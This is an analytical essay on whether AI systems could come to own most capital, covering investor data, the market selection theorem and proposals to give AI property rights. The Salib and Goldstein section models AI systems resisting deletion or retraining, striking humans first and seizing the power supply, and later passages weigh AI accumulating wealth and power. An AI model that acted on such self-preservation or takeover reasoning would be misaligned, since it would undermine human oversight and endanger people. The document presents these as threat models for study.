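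But her best guess is that AI systems will easily beat people at absorbing human knowledge and at coordinating, which could leave them in an even better position than the argument from individual intelligence implies. Ngo, like Patel, points to the advantage of copying. Software can pass on everything it has learned in the time it takes to copy a file, whereas a surgeon needs more than twenty years of education and her skill is lost when she dies.

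This concession makes Henrich's thesis much less reassuring, because if shared knowledge made humans powerful, a party that shares knowledge faster should become more powerful still. The part of Grace's objection that remains is that people may refuse to give AI systems money, legal rights or positions of trust. That would limit what the systems themselves could accumulate, though not what their owners could.

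### Elephants and gnats

Species of every level of intelligence live side by side, and Grace points out that elephants do not rule gnats. If more intelligence always meant more control, we would expect apes and elephants to have more control than most other species. Instead, apes are rare, elephants have lost most of their range, and insects are everywhere.

The obvious reply is that intelligence has to pass a threshold before it brings much power. Below it, an animal can't store what it learns outside its own head or a small group, so each generation starts nearly from scratch. Elephants and gnats are both below the threshold, while an AI system trained on human writing starts above it. This reading fits the evidence well, but only one living species has crossed the threshold, and nobody can predict from one case what a second would do.

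*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that the evolutionary record undermines the idea that general intelligence is obviously valuable. It gives particular weight to the objection that only an intelligent species could deliberately prevent a mass extinction. It replies that no species has yet shown it can prevent its own extinction, and that intelligence has added dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. But this argument concerns survival, and a species can survive without controlling anything. Cockroaches, for example, may well outlast us without ever controlling what happens to the forests.

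### Why animals are poor models for owners

People have never had to buy anything from an animal. An animal can't hold title to land, sign a contract or sue, and the law treats most animals as either property or unowned. When the American hotel owner Leona Helmsley died in 2007, she left $12 million in trust for her dog, Trouble. A judge cut the sum to $2 million. Trouble lived comfortably on the money only because human trustees spent it on her and human courts could make them do so.

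The animal case doesn't test the lawful claim. It is better evidence for the expropriation claim, because humans took what they wanted from creatures that couldn't enforce a boundary. People facing AI would start with titles, contracts and courts, which animals never had, but these don't guarantee protection. The Cherokee had treaties and a favourable Supreme Court ruling, and they were still forced off their land.

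Grace also argues that people don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. She disagrees with the usual explanation, that ants have nothing we want, because she thinks they could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes. By her rough estimate, a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. AI systems could communicate with us, so she thinks the comparison with ants is misleading.

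Critics reply that trade requires more than communication. The ants would also have to keep their agreements, and people would have to lack a cheaper way to get the work done. People understand dogs fairly well, and dogs understand rewards, but our ancestors bred wolves into animals that would do what people wanted instead of negotiating with them. If machines could eventually do everything people do at a lower cost, communication alone would not give them a reason to keep paying us.

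### American horses after 1915

Horses could follow instructions and did work that people badly needed. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915, when they pulled ploughs, delivery wagons and guns. By 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over this work, it had about 3 million. Owners bred fewer foals and sold many of the older animals for slaughter.

The machines that replaced horses were not more intelligent. A milkman's horse could learn the route and walk to the next house by itself, which no lorry of the time could do. Tractors replaced horses because they did the work more cheaply. The economic historian Gregory Clark points out in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always some wage at which horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Korinek fears that human workers' wages could likewise fall below what they need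 to live on.

Around 1915, American farmers used roughly 90 million acres, about a quarter of their harvested cropland, to feed horses and mules, or about 3.5 acres per animal. If a horse had owned its 3.5 acres, and a court had enforced its title, it could have kept eating after tractors made its labour worthless. But the land belonged to the farmers, who switched it to crops and livestock they could sell. Tractors owned nothing either, so the gains went to farmers, manufacturers and people who bought food.

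Several million horses live in the United States today, mostly because people enjoy riding and racing them. People are in a stronger position than horses because they can own land and shares, vote, and decide for themselves whether to have children. But the poorer half of American households hold only about 2.5 percent of household wealth. Without a pension or public support, many of them would depend on their labour almost as completely as working horses did.

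### Stretching the human range

Chimpanzees, humans and future machines might differ in ability far more than any two people do, and a narrow range weakens a correlation. Personnel psychologists often face this problem, because they want to know how well a test predicts performance among all applicants but can measure performance only among those hired, most of whom scored well. They use a standard formula to correct for it.

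Suppose ability and wealth have a correlation of r among people. With both in standard deviations, each extra unit of ability goes with r units of wealth, and everything else contributes a variance of 1 − r². Now imagine a group whose ability is u times as spread out, while the line and the scatter around it stay the same. Ability then contributes r²u² to the variance of wealth, so the total is r²u² + 1 − r², or 1 + r²(u² − 1). The new correlation is the square root of ability's share of that total:

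r' = ru ÷ √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

The table gives results for a weak correlation of 0.16, the 0.24 estimated earlier for American wealth, and the 0.30 in the American income data.

| Correlation among people | Twice the spread | Five times the spread | Ten times the spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

So a weak correlation among people is compatible with a very strong one across a wider range of minds, and human data do not rule out a take-all outcome. But this is no evidence that one will happen, because the formula assumes that the same straight line continues far beyond the data. With a wide enough range, the formula turns any positive correlation into a strong one. For example, a correlation of 0.01 becomes 0.71 when the spread is 100 times as large.

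Extrapolating a correlation beyond the human range can go badly wrong, as height shows. Taller people earn slightly more, and if the correlation is 0.15, stretching the spread in height fivefold raises it to 0.60. That doesn't imply that a person four metres tall would be rich, because the link between height and pay depends on how people treat one another within the ordinary range of heights and would break down outside it. The link between intelligence and wealth might become steeper outside the human range or flatten out. Even within that range, the Swedish and Finnish studies differ on its shape near the top.

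Nobody knows the right value of u either. Grace argues from chess that people may differ more than we think. The best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. She cites guesses that amateur play is between 400 and 2,800 points better than random moves. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion in a match until 1997. If the human range is that wide in other fields, a machine could be better than everyone alive without being five times as far out as the formula's example assumes. Much of the range in chess comes from practice, though, so it doesn't measure differences in intelligence alone.

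Other animals can't supply the missing data because they don't follow the human trend linking intelligence to wealth. If they did, wild mammals should control far more resources than insects, but termites alone outweigh all wild mammals by about seven to one.

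## Skilled investors, and capital run by AI

Humans took land from other animals, which no law protected. A party with a much smaller advantage could in principle come to own nearly everything lawfully, if that advantage made its wealth grow slightly faster than everyone else's for long enough. Investors are the best people to study for such an advantage, because everyone who buys a share at the same moment pays about the same price, so those who judge its value better should earn higher returns.

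### What Finnish investors earned

Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa (2009), in *IQ and Stock Market Participation*, matched the army test scores of 158,044 men in and around Helsinki, all aged 47 or younger, with their tax returns and shareholdings in 2000. The table compares the lowest and highest of the army's nine score bands.

| | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly income from work | €16,062 | €31,707 |
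| Taxable net worth | €3,627 | €43,619 |
| Owned a home | 28% | 43% |
| Owned shares | 8% | 41% |

The top band earned twice as much as the bottom band and owned twelve times as much. The wealth gap was so large partly because the bottom band owned almost nothing. Its wealth equaled less than three months of its income, compared with about 16 months for the top band.

When Grinblatt and his co-authors compared men with similar income, wealth, occupation and local levels of schooling, the gap in share ownership was still 17.6 percentage points. Bloomberg News reported 21 points for the published version. The gap was 23 points among the wealthiest tenth of men, so a shortage of money to invest can't explain it. Differences in scores between brothers also predicted which of them owned shares, so family background is an unlikely explanation.

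Staying out of the stock market is expensive. If shares return 6 percent a year after inflation and a savings account returns 2 percent, €10,000 grows to about €103,000 in shares over 40 years but only about €22,000 in the account. But anyone can get the higher return by buying an index fund, without being good at picking shares.

*IQ and Stock Market Trading* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2011) followed Finnish men's portfolios from 1995 to 2002 to find out whether clever investors also pick better shares. The top scorers earned 14.8 percent a year, 2.2 percentage points more than men with below-average scores. If the groups were equally good, a gap that large would appear by chance about 8 percent of the time. Giving more weight to the days when more of a group's members were in the market widened the gap to 4.9 points, which chance would produce only 1 percent of the time. Many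 low scorers had first bought technology shares around the peak of 2000. The published article kept both estimates, according to CBS News' *Being smarter means a better investing experience*.

The data cover only eight years, during which Nokia dominated the Finnish market, and they leave out mutual funds. But low scorers were more likely to have habits that could produce a lasting gap, such as holding on to shares that had lost money, which also meant they paid more tax than necessary, and buying what other small investors had just bought. *Superior Information or a Psychological Bias?* reports a similar gap among investors who put most of their money into a few shares. Those with high cognitive ability earned better returns for the risk they took, while those with low ability did poorly.

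If the top scorers earn 7 percent a year and the others 4.8 percent, a sum invested by a top scorer will be worth 2.3 times as much after 40 years as the same sum invested by anyone else. If the top 4 percent of scorers started with 8 percent of all wealth and nobody spent anything, they would need about 340 years at these rates to own 99 percent of it.

The advantage might not last long, because it depends on constantly finding new bargains. *Do Smart Investors Outperform Dumb Investors?* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2009), an earlier version of the research, found that shares the top scorers had bought in the last day or two beat the low scorers' purchases by about 11 percent a year. For purchases more than a month old, the difference was negligible. Bargains are also harder to exploit with €10 billion than with €10,000, because larger purchases push up the price.

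The published version of the share-ownership study, as summarised by CFA Institute (2012), a professional body for investment analysts, gives a much smaller estimate. For a portfolio with 30 percent risk, a measure of how much its returns vary, the lowest scorers earned at least 0.21 to 0.33 percentage points a year less than the highest. Over 40 years, that adds up to 9 to 14 percent. Grinblatt and his co-authors suggest that compounded returns may explain as much of the wealth gap between high and low scorers as earnings do. If so, most of the effect must come from owning shares at all, or from differences in returns larger than this minimum.

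### Returns in Norway

Norway taxed wealth as well as income, so its records show what people owned and what they earned on it. Andreas Fagereng and three co-authors used twelve years of these records in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (2020). They found large differences in returns, even among people who held the same type of asset. Annual returns on net worth were 18 percentage points higher for people at the 90th percentile of net worth than for people at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax.

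Some of this gap arises because high returns make people rich, and some because rich people can take more risk. But the same people tended to earn high returns year after year. Fagereng and his co-authors attribute this persistence partly to stable differences in risk and in the size of people's fortunes, and partly to financial knowledge and talent for business. They didn't have test scores, so they couldn't tell how much of the persistence was due to intelligence. Returns were also correlated between parents and children, which would help a family's advantage compound across generations.

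### The market selection theorem

If better judgement could compound without interruption, the trader with the most accurate beliefs would end up with nearly all the wealth. Alvaro Sandroni, in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), and Lawrence Blume and David Easley, in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), proved versions of this result, known as the market selection theorem, for complete markets in which all traders are equally patient.

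Markets are complete if people can buy or sell a claim on every possible future event. One contract might pay $1 only if Nokia's share price doubles by June and the harvest fails. A worker could also sell everything she will ever earn. Each trader then has a survival index:

survival index = log β − D

The discount factor β measures patience. A trader with a β of 0.98 values a benefit next year at 98 percent of the same benefit now. D is the relative entropy of her beliefs, which measures how far they are from the truth:

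D = the sum, over all outcomes, of true probability × log(true probability ÷ believed probability)

D is zero if her beliefs are exactly right and positive otherwise. The trader with the highest index eventually holds nearly everything.

Suppose that a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. A knows this, but B thinks the coin is fair. Before each toss they divide all their wealth between claims that pay on heads and claims that pay on tails, in proportion to their beliefs. A puts 60 percent on heads and B puts 50 percent. Since both pay the same prices, heads multiplies A's wealth relative to B's by 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. The average growth per toss is:

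0.6 × log 1.2 + 0.4 × log 0.8 = 0.020

This is also the relative entropy of B's beliefs. A therefore gains about 2 percent a round on B. If they started with equal amounts, then after 100 tosses with 60 heads she is 7.5 times as rich as B and has 88 percent of the total. B can still be ahead through luck, which happens about 18 percent of the time after 100 tosses but less than one time in a thousand after 1,000.

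So far neither trader has spent anything. If A has a discount factor of 0.96 and B has one of 0.98, then in this example A spends 4 percent of her wealth each round and B spends 2 percent. A's index is log 0.96 = −0.0408, and B's is log 0.98 − 0.0201 = −0.0403. Because B's index is slightly higher, B eventually ends up with nearly everything, despite having the wrong beliefs.

B wins extremely slowly, because his extra patience barely makes up for his mistake. After 10,000 rounds, A would still have about a 40 percent chance of being ahead. If she spent 6 percent a round, B would gain on her by about 2 percent a round.

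This extends Jones's argument that the most patient country would end up owning all the world's capital. Patience alone decides who ends up with the capital only if everyone's beliefs are equally accurate. The theorem concerns accurate beliefs about things people can bet on. A brilliant physicist with foolish ideas about share prices would lose her money to someone who understood only share prices. The proofs assume that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. In a growing economy, traders' attitudes to risk can also affect who survives.

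### What interrupts it among people

An index fund protects people who know they are bad at judging investments. In the coin example, a third trader, C, buys the same fraction of every claim on offer without forming an opinion about the coin. If she owns 20 percent of the wealth, she gets 20 percent of whatever the claims pay out. As long as she saves at the average rate, her share stays at 20 percent, and any share A gains comes from B.

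Real markets are also far from complete. Nobody can legally sell her entire future labour, so someone who loses all her savings still gets paid next month and can start again. Blume and Easley show that in incomplete markets, a trader with wrong beliefs can drive out one with correct beliefs. For example, someone who is too optimistic about returns may save so much that he becomes richer than a realist.

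People also want to spend their money. An investor who earns two percentage points more than everyone else each year doesn't increase her share of total wealth if she also spends an extra two percent of her wealth each year.

When a skilled investor dies, her children may not share her talent, and they may have to divide the estate. With the Finnish gap of 2.2 points a year, her fortune grows by a factor of about 1.9 relative to others over 30 years. If she has twice as many children as the average investor, each child starts with slightly less relative to other heirs than she had relative to other investors at the start.

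Taxes slow the process too. A 30 percent tax on all investment income would shrink that gap to about 1.5 points. A yearly 2 percent tax on only the largest fortunes would nearly eliminate the gap for their owners.

### Christiano on machine intelligence

In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asks how many of these obstacles would remain in an economy run by machines. He starts from a deliberately crude model in which some people invest everything they control and others spend part of it. The investors' share grows until they hold almost everything, and after that each investor's share stays roughly fixed. Someone with 1 percent of the world's resources could then expect to keep that share for a very long time.

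He thinks the model fails today mainly because the world's most important resource is people, and nobody can own the next generation. Someone who owns 1 percent of all capital gets only about 0.3 percent of the world's income, since most income goes to wages. Governments tax her share, and when she dies, she has to leave her wealth to people who want somewhat different things.

Machine intelligence could change all of this. An owner of 1 percent of the machines would also get 1 percent of the income from their work. She could appoint a machine manager that shared her aims exactly, and copies of it could manage her wealth indefinitely. Christiano even thinks machines might win political representation, in which case machine voters that shared her aims could defend her wealth against redistribution.

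He calls this outcome plausible but far from certain. It would preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when machines took over the work, whether or not the owners were clever. But he warns that the transition could shift influence to machines with aims very different from ours.

### When the cleverest investors own nothing

A later essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, draws a stronger conclusion about inequality. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, wrote it with Dwarkesh Patel. The essay begins with the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to become more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

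They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. When the rich buy more machines, each additional machine earns less and workers become more valuable, so capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between about 20 and 40 percent. If robots can do all the work, additional machines no longer need additional workers, and capital's share rises towards 100 percent.

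Ownership is already very unequal. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, while the wealthiest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of household-owned publicly traded shares. Many people's main asset is a house, which would be of little use for building or running robots. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could push the Gini coefficient for income to about 0.95, even if everyone saved and earned returns at the same rate. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

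In practice, people save at different rates, and large investors can buy into private companies that small investors can't. Trammell and Patel note that private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 to 19 percent since 2000. Without heavy taxes on capital, they expect nearly everything to end up with those who were richest at the start, saved the most and took the right amount of risk.

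By the right amount of risk, they mean roughly the amount set by the Kelly rule, which is to maximise the average logarithm of wealth. At even odds on the 60 percent coin, that means betting 20 percent of your money on heads each time, and your wealth then typically grows by about 2 percent a toss. Someone who knows the odds just as well but bets 40 percent will typically lose about 0.2 percent a toss and eventually go broke. Risk-taking decides the outcome here because Trammell and Patel assume equal saving rates. In Blume and Easley's theorem, traders also choose how much to save, so attitudes to risk don't affect the outcome.

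An investor's own intelligence hardly matters in this future, because people with the same budget can all buy equally good investment advice from AI. The AI systems own nothing and are themselves capital, so a family can leave an AI entrepreneur to its children as it would a factory. Although AI is the most capable party and does the work, the profits go to the heirs of people who were rich in the 21st century.

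The blog Astral Codex Ten also considers a future with equally good AI advisers, but in its version inequality stays fixed instead of growing. As in Christiano's model, nobody's share changes if everyone earns the same return, provided they also save at the same rate. In the blog's extreme example, investments grow a thousandfold in a year, so someone who saves half of a $50,000 basic income has $25 million a year later, while a friend who spent it all has nothing.

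It is doubtful that all investors will get equally good advice. A company with the best AI system could keep it private and trade against everyone else. Trammell and Patel accept that some investors might profit from private knowledge early on, but they expect the advantage to fade as that knowledge goes out of date. Better advice may also cost more. If the best system costs $1 billion a year to run, someone with $1 trillion could run it for 0.1 percent of her wealth a year, while small savers would have to pool their money in a fund.

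### If AI systems could own capital

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that the conclusion follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but he objects to the assumption that humans remain the owners. He argues that the best returns would go to AI systems told to pursue them, so AI systems would end up with all capital if they could own it. He finds it funny that Trammell and Patel expect charitable trusts to become major owners but don't consider AI systems. He also doubts that such systems would respect human property rights.

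The market selection theorem supports part of his argument. An AI system that traded for itself would only have to spend less than people do; it wouldn't need better judgement than the systems trading for them. People want houses, holidays and medical care, whereas software needs electricity and computers, and much of that spending counts as investment because it helps the software earn more. It also doesn't have to save for old age or divide its wealth among children.

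The theorem doesn't guarantee that AI systems would take everything, because it doesn't depend on whether an investor is human. An AI system might want to spend its money, for example on research with no commercial value, and a human investor with a very patient trust could match a patient AI system.

A trust could also become hard to distinguish from an AI owner. If an AI system manages a fund under rules that prevent any heir from touching the money for a thousand years, people own it only in a legal sense. American foundations generally have to spend 5 percent of their assets each year, but Trammell and Patel point out that this would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

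One reader of their essay argued that index funds would give people little protection, because a rapid transition would create new kinds of capital that no fund yet included and that AI systems understood better than people did. This is a serious problem, because C in the coin example keeps her share only if she can buy some of everything. If she couldn't invest in the fastest-growing 10 percent of the economy, she would fall behind even with perfect advice about the rest.

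### Whether capital's share would reach 100 percent

The economist Brian Albrecht questions an earlier step in the argument. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70 or 80 percent. But he argues that reaching 100 percent would require either machines that can perfectly replace people in every task or capital that keeps growing without limit relative to labour.

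For capital to grow without limit, each additional machine must earn enough to cover its own loss of value and give people a reason to save. Fast progress makes this harder because new computer chips quickly make older ones obsolete. If equipment loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want a 3 percent annual return, investments must earn 33 percent before depreciation, however many machines already exist. Once the return falls below that, investment only replaces old machines, and workers keep some share of income.

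But obsolescence should slow if technology eventually approaches its physical limits. Investors would then accept a lower return, and capital could grow further until it ran short of land or energy.

Albrecht's argument is about how income is divided between capital and labour. It limits the share of income that owners of capital can take, but it doesn't settle who owns the capital. If capital receives 70 percent of all income and one party owns all the capital, that party gets 70 percent of the income, while everyone else lives on the remaining 30 percent and has no wealth.

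He also thinks a tax on capital would hurt workers during the transition. If savers insist on 4 percent after tax and the government takes a fifth of investment returns, companies can raise money only for projects that earn at least 5 percent. They won't build a factory that would earn 4.5 percent, which leaves workers with fewer machines and lower wages. Trammell and Patel accept that such a tax would slow growth, but they think it is still worthwhile for anyone who wants to limit inequality.

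### Wages that don't cover food

How much people would depend on owning capital depends partly on whether they could still live on their wages. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall too low to live on within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years.

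His argument, published by Epoch AI, uses a standard equation for total output, where A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital and W is land:

output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is proportional to A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ when land is fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.6, b is 0.35 and c is 0.05. If AGI multiplies the supply of labour by 100 while capital and technology stay the same, wages fall by 84 percent. If capital also grows 100-fold, wages fall by only 21 percent, and better technology could easily make up for that.

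In the second case, output and land rent both grow 79-fold. A day's wage would buy a fifth less of other goods, but it would rent only a hundredth as much land as before.

Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years as AGI speeds up innovation. But technology can't improve forever, and the supply of AGI workers could keep growing until wages barely covered the electricity needed to run one. Economists often reply that people would still have a comparative advantage in some tasks, because a machine doing them would have to give up more valuable work elsewhere. Barnett answers that this ensures people will have something useful to do, but not that the pay will cover their food. He doesn't predict starvation, though, because people could live on dividends, government benefits or charity.

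### A smaller share or a smaller amount

Whether a shrinking share leaves people poorer depends partly on what their capital earns. Suppose people own 99 percent of all capital and AI-run trusts own the other 1 percent. Both earn the same return after running costs, but people spend 3 percent of their wealth each year and the trusts spend nothing. The table shows what happens to people's wealth if they have no other income and nobody pays tax.

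| Years later | People's share of all capital | Their wealth if returns are 5% | Their wealth if returns are 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99% | starting amount | starting amount |
| 150 | 51% | 16 times as much | 20% of it |
| 300 | 1% | 240 times as much | 4% of it |

People's share falls equally fast in both cases, because the speed depends only on how much more they spend than the trusts. With returns of 5 percent, people would be far richer after 300 years than at the start, unless the price of something they needed, such as land, rose faster than their wealth. With returns of 2 percent, they would spend their capital until it was nearly gone.

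Mowshowitz wouldn't mind someone else owning galaxies if he and the people he loved had a thousand times as much as now and never aged. But he worries that great wealth turns into political power, which its owners could use to take the rest. Patel objects to such inequality in itself.

A small tax would raise a lot of money if people could still enforce it. In the table's final year, a yearly tax of 1 percent on the trusts would bring in almost as much as everything people owned was worth. But capital can move. Trammell and Patel point out that if returns were 100 percent a year, an investor could have twice as much capital in a low-tax country as in a high-tax one within a year by putting all new investment in the low-tax country.

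Governments could also give people capital. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) arranges the proposals by how much control each gives citizens. A universal basic income pays everyone cash, so people depend on governments to keep paying it. A sovereign wealth fund, like Alaska's, owns shares for the public and pays out dividends. Universal basic capital gives each person their own shares, usually with a vote in how the company is run.

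At the extreme, citizens could also get a device that shuts down their part of the machinery, which would let people without jobs do something much like a strike. Trammell and Ho admit that this would be dangerous if done badly. They also note that rich countries already support many people whose labour is worth little, especially the elderly, so cash payments might last longer than critics fear.

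If people were free to sell their shares, some would spend the money or lose it to better investors, and without wages they would have no way to start again. Some versions of universal basic capital therefore limit sales. In terms of the market selection theorem, these limits deliberately keep markets incomplete, because people can't lose shares that the law doesn't let them sell.

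## A proposal to let AI systems own property

The future Trammell and Patel describe, in which AI systems do all the work and own nothing, is consistent with current law. A chatbot can't own a house or sue a customer who doesn't pay. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems have no legal rights or duties and, like other software, belong to the companies that create them. An owner may copy, alter or delete a system at will, and the police and courts will act against anyone who interferes.

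No country is known to recognise an AI system as an owner. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, but the Commission never proposed one. Some American states have since ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. Only a legal person can own property, so these laws also rule out ownership by AI. In 2025 an Ohio legislator introduced a bill that would expressly bar AI systems from owning property.

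Software might be able to control property almost as an owner does, without holding legal title to it. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law would let someone set up a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. The company would own the assets and the program would decide what to do with them. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this.

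Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, want to give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. They argue that this would make people safer, whether or not AI systems can suffer or deserve anything.

### Why each side would strike first

Salib and Goldstein consider systems roughly as capable as people, with goals that differ somewhat from what their owners wanted. If a system shares 40 percent of a company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The system can't pursue its own goals once the company has deleted or retrained it, so it has a reason to resist. Because the government would help the company, the system also has a reason to disable everybody who might step in.

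In their model, humans and AI are two players, and each chooses to attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes switching the AI off or retraining it. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for AI either way, and the same is true for humans, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but the players meet only once because the winner permanently disarms the loser.

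The result depends on the assumption that each side gains by striking first. If a surprise attack destroyed so much that the attacker got only 2,500, each side would do better not to attack a peaceful opponent, and peace could hold without new rights. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit the situation and say they chose the hardest one to escape.

Threats of punishment don't help in this game, because a system that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help. Suppose such a right shifts 1,500 of the humans' 5,000 to an AI system that obeys them. The system then gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, while humans get 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The transfer must exceed 1,000 to make obeying better for the system than attacking, and it must leave humans with more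 than 3,000, so it can work only if a one-sided attack is worth more than 4,000 to humans. The system would also have good reason to doubt that people would keep honouring a right that only costs them money.

### How contracts change the game

Trade is a small prisoner's dilemma if nobody enforces contracts. A buyer who already has the goods does best by not paying, so the seller doesn't deliver. If a court can make whoever breaks the contract pay compensation, both sides do better by keeping it. With enforceable contracts, an AI system might develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked.

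The two sides couldn't simply sign a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Small deals are enforceable, and their gains add up. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth 5,000, but it ends all future trade. After 1,667 deals, trade has brought each side 5,001, which makes it the better choice.

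Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less than immediate ones. They say that including it would generally just increase the number of deals required. But discounting also puts a ceiling on what trade can be worth. If each deal counts for a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of deals is worth:

3 + 3(1 − d) + 3(1 − d)² + … = 3 ÷ d

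This exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06 percent. That limit is equivalent to a discount of about 20 percent a year with daily deals, but only 3 percent with weekly ones. The discount has to include both impatience and any chance that trade will end. In the model, peace is therefore the better choice if deals are frequent or large, and if neither side expects to stop needing the other soon.

Even when trade is worth more than a surprise attack, it isn't the only stable outcome. Someone who expects an attack still does better by attacking, since 1,000 beats nothing. If long-run trade is worth V to each side, trading is the better bet only when the chance that the other side will also trade is above:

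1,000 ÷ (V − 4,000)

Each side needs only a one-in-six chance that the other will trade too if trade is worth 10,000, but has to be 91 percent sure if it is worth 5,100. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak, so that people can show they mean to keep trading.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less conflict between the two faiths today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These studies are encouraging, but they concern people of similar ability who could not expect to manage without each other permanently.

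### How much people would keep

Peace does not require an equal split. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40 percent.

The same arithmetic protects people much less if AI systems are far stronger. Suppose AI systems have a 99 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1 percent of resources. They can expect about 98 percent of the total by fighting, and people can expect about 1 percent. Both sides still prefer peace if people hold between about 1 and 2 percent. If people hold more, the AI systems would gain by fighting unless future trade were worth the difference. So both sides can have a reason to keep the peace even when their power is very unequal, but that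 peace may leave people with so little that the AI systems own nearly everything without a war.

Future trade could protect a larger share, but only if people have something to sell. They could sell land and other resources, but that trade would stop once AI systems had bought what they wanted, so in the long run the proposal depends on people being able to sell their labour.

Salib and Goldstein argue that people could keep finding work even if AI systems were better at everything. They compare an AI system to Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays Betty, a slower accountant, $300. Hiring Betty makes sense because Alice's time is limited. An AI system could copy itself, so it would more likely be limited by computer chips or energy.

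If chips are the scarce input, an AI system might hire people to look after its servers, since people don't need chips to live. If energy is the scarce input, people compete with the system for energy and do less with each unit. Salib and Goldstein accept that the system would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. They hope that a very capable system would invent fusion reactors and make energy plentiful. But chips run on electricity, so energy stays scarce for as long as a system can keep adding chips.

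The proposal would not give AI systems every right that people have. It excludes rights to make copies, to improve themselves or to keep secrets, on the grounds that these would endanger people. It would also require AI systems that own property to do things like record what they use their computers for. These rules are partly meant to stop a system from using its wages to become powerful enough to do without people.

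They argue that property rights are still more likely to reduce danger than to increase it, because conflict is practically certain without such rights. They derive that near-certainty from their model rather than from evidence. If the real chance of conflict without these rights were 10 percent, letting AI systems build up money and influence might well raise it.

### Owners who produce nothing

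In Guive Assadi's version, *The case for AI property rights*, people don't need to sell anything. He imagines a world where AI systems do all the work and people live off their land and shares. People would no longer own the AI systems, but they could own companies that supply the systems with computers or data.

Assadi thinks AI systems would let people who no longer work keep their property, because if anyone unproductive can lose everything, each system will face the same rule when a newer model takes its job. In an interview with Filan, he describes an economy with weak, middling and strong AI systems. If people lost their property, the weak systems would realise they could be next. The strong ones might not be afraid for themselves, but they would rely on the others' work, and frightened workers might strike or demand higher pay.

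This extends Hanson's point that one robbery makes the next one easier. It also answers the objection that the young refrain from robbing the old only because they expect to grow old themselves. Although an AI system can't become an old person, it can become an old AI system. But Assadi tells Filan that he doesn't want to rely much on the comparison with retirees, because people have special norms about the elderly. He suggests that AI systems might want to retire and enjoy their money, but doesn't rely on that either.

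Assadi's favourite comparison is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards.

Alaska is an easy case, though, because its trillion dollars is only about 0.6 percent of American household wealth. By the break-even rule used for retirees, a robbery is a bad deal for the average robber if it increases their own risk of losing everything by more than the victims' share of all wealth. For Alaska, an added risk of just over 0.6 percent would outweigh the gain.

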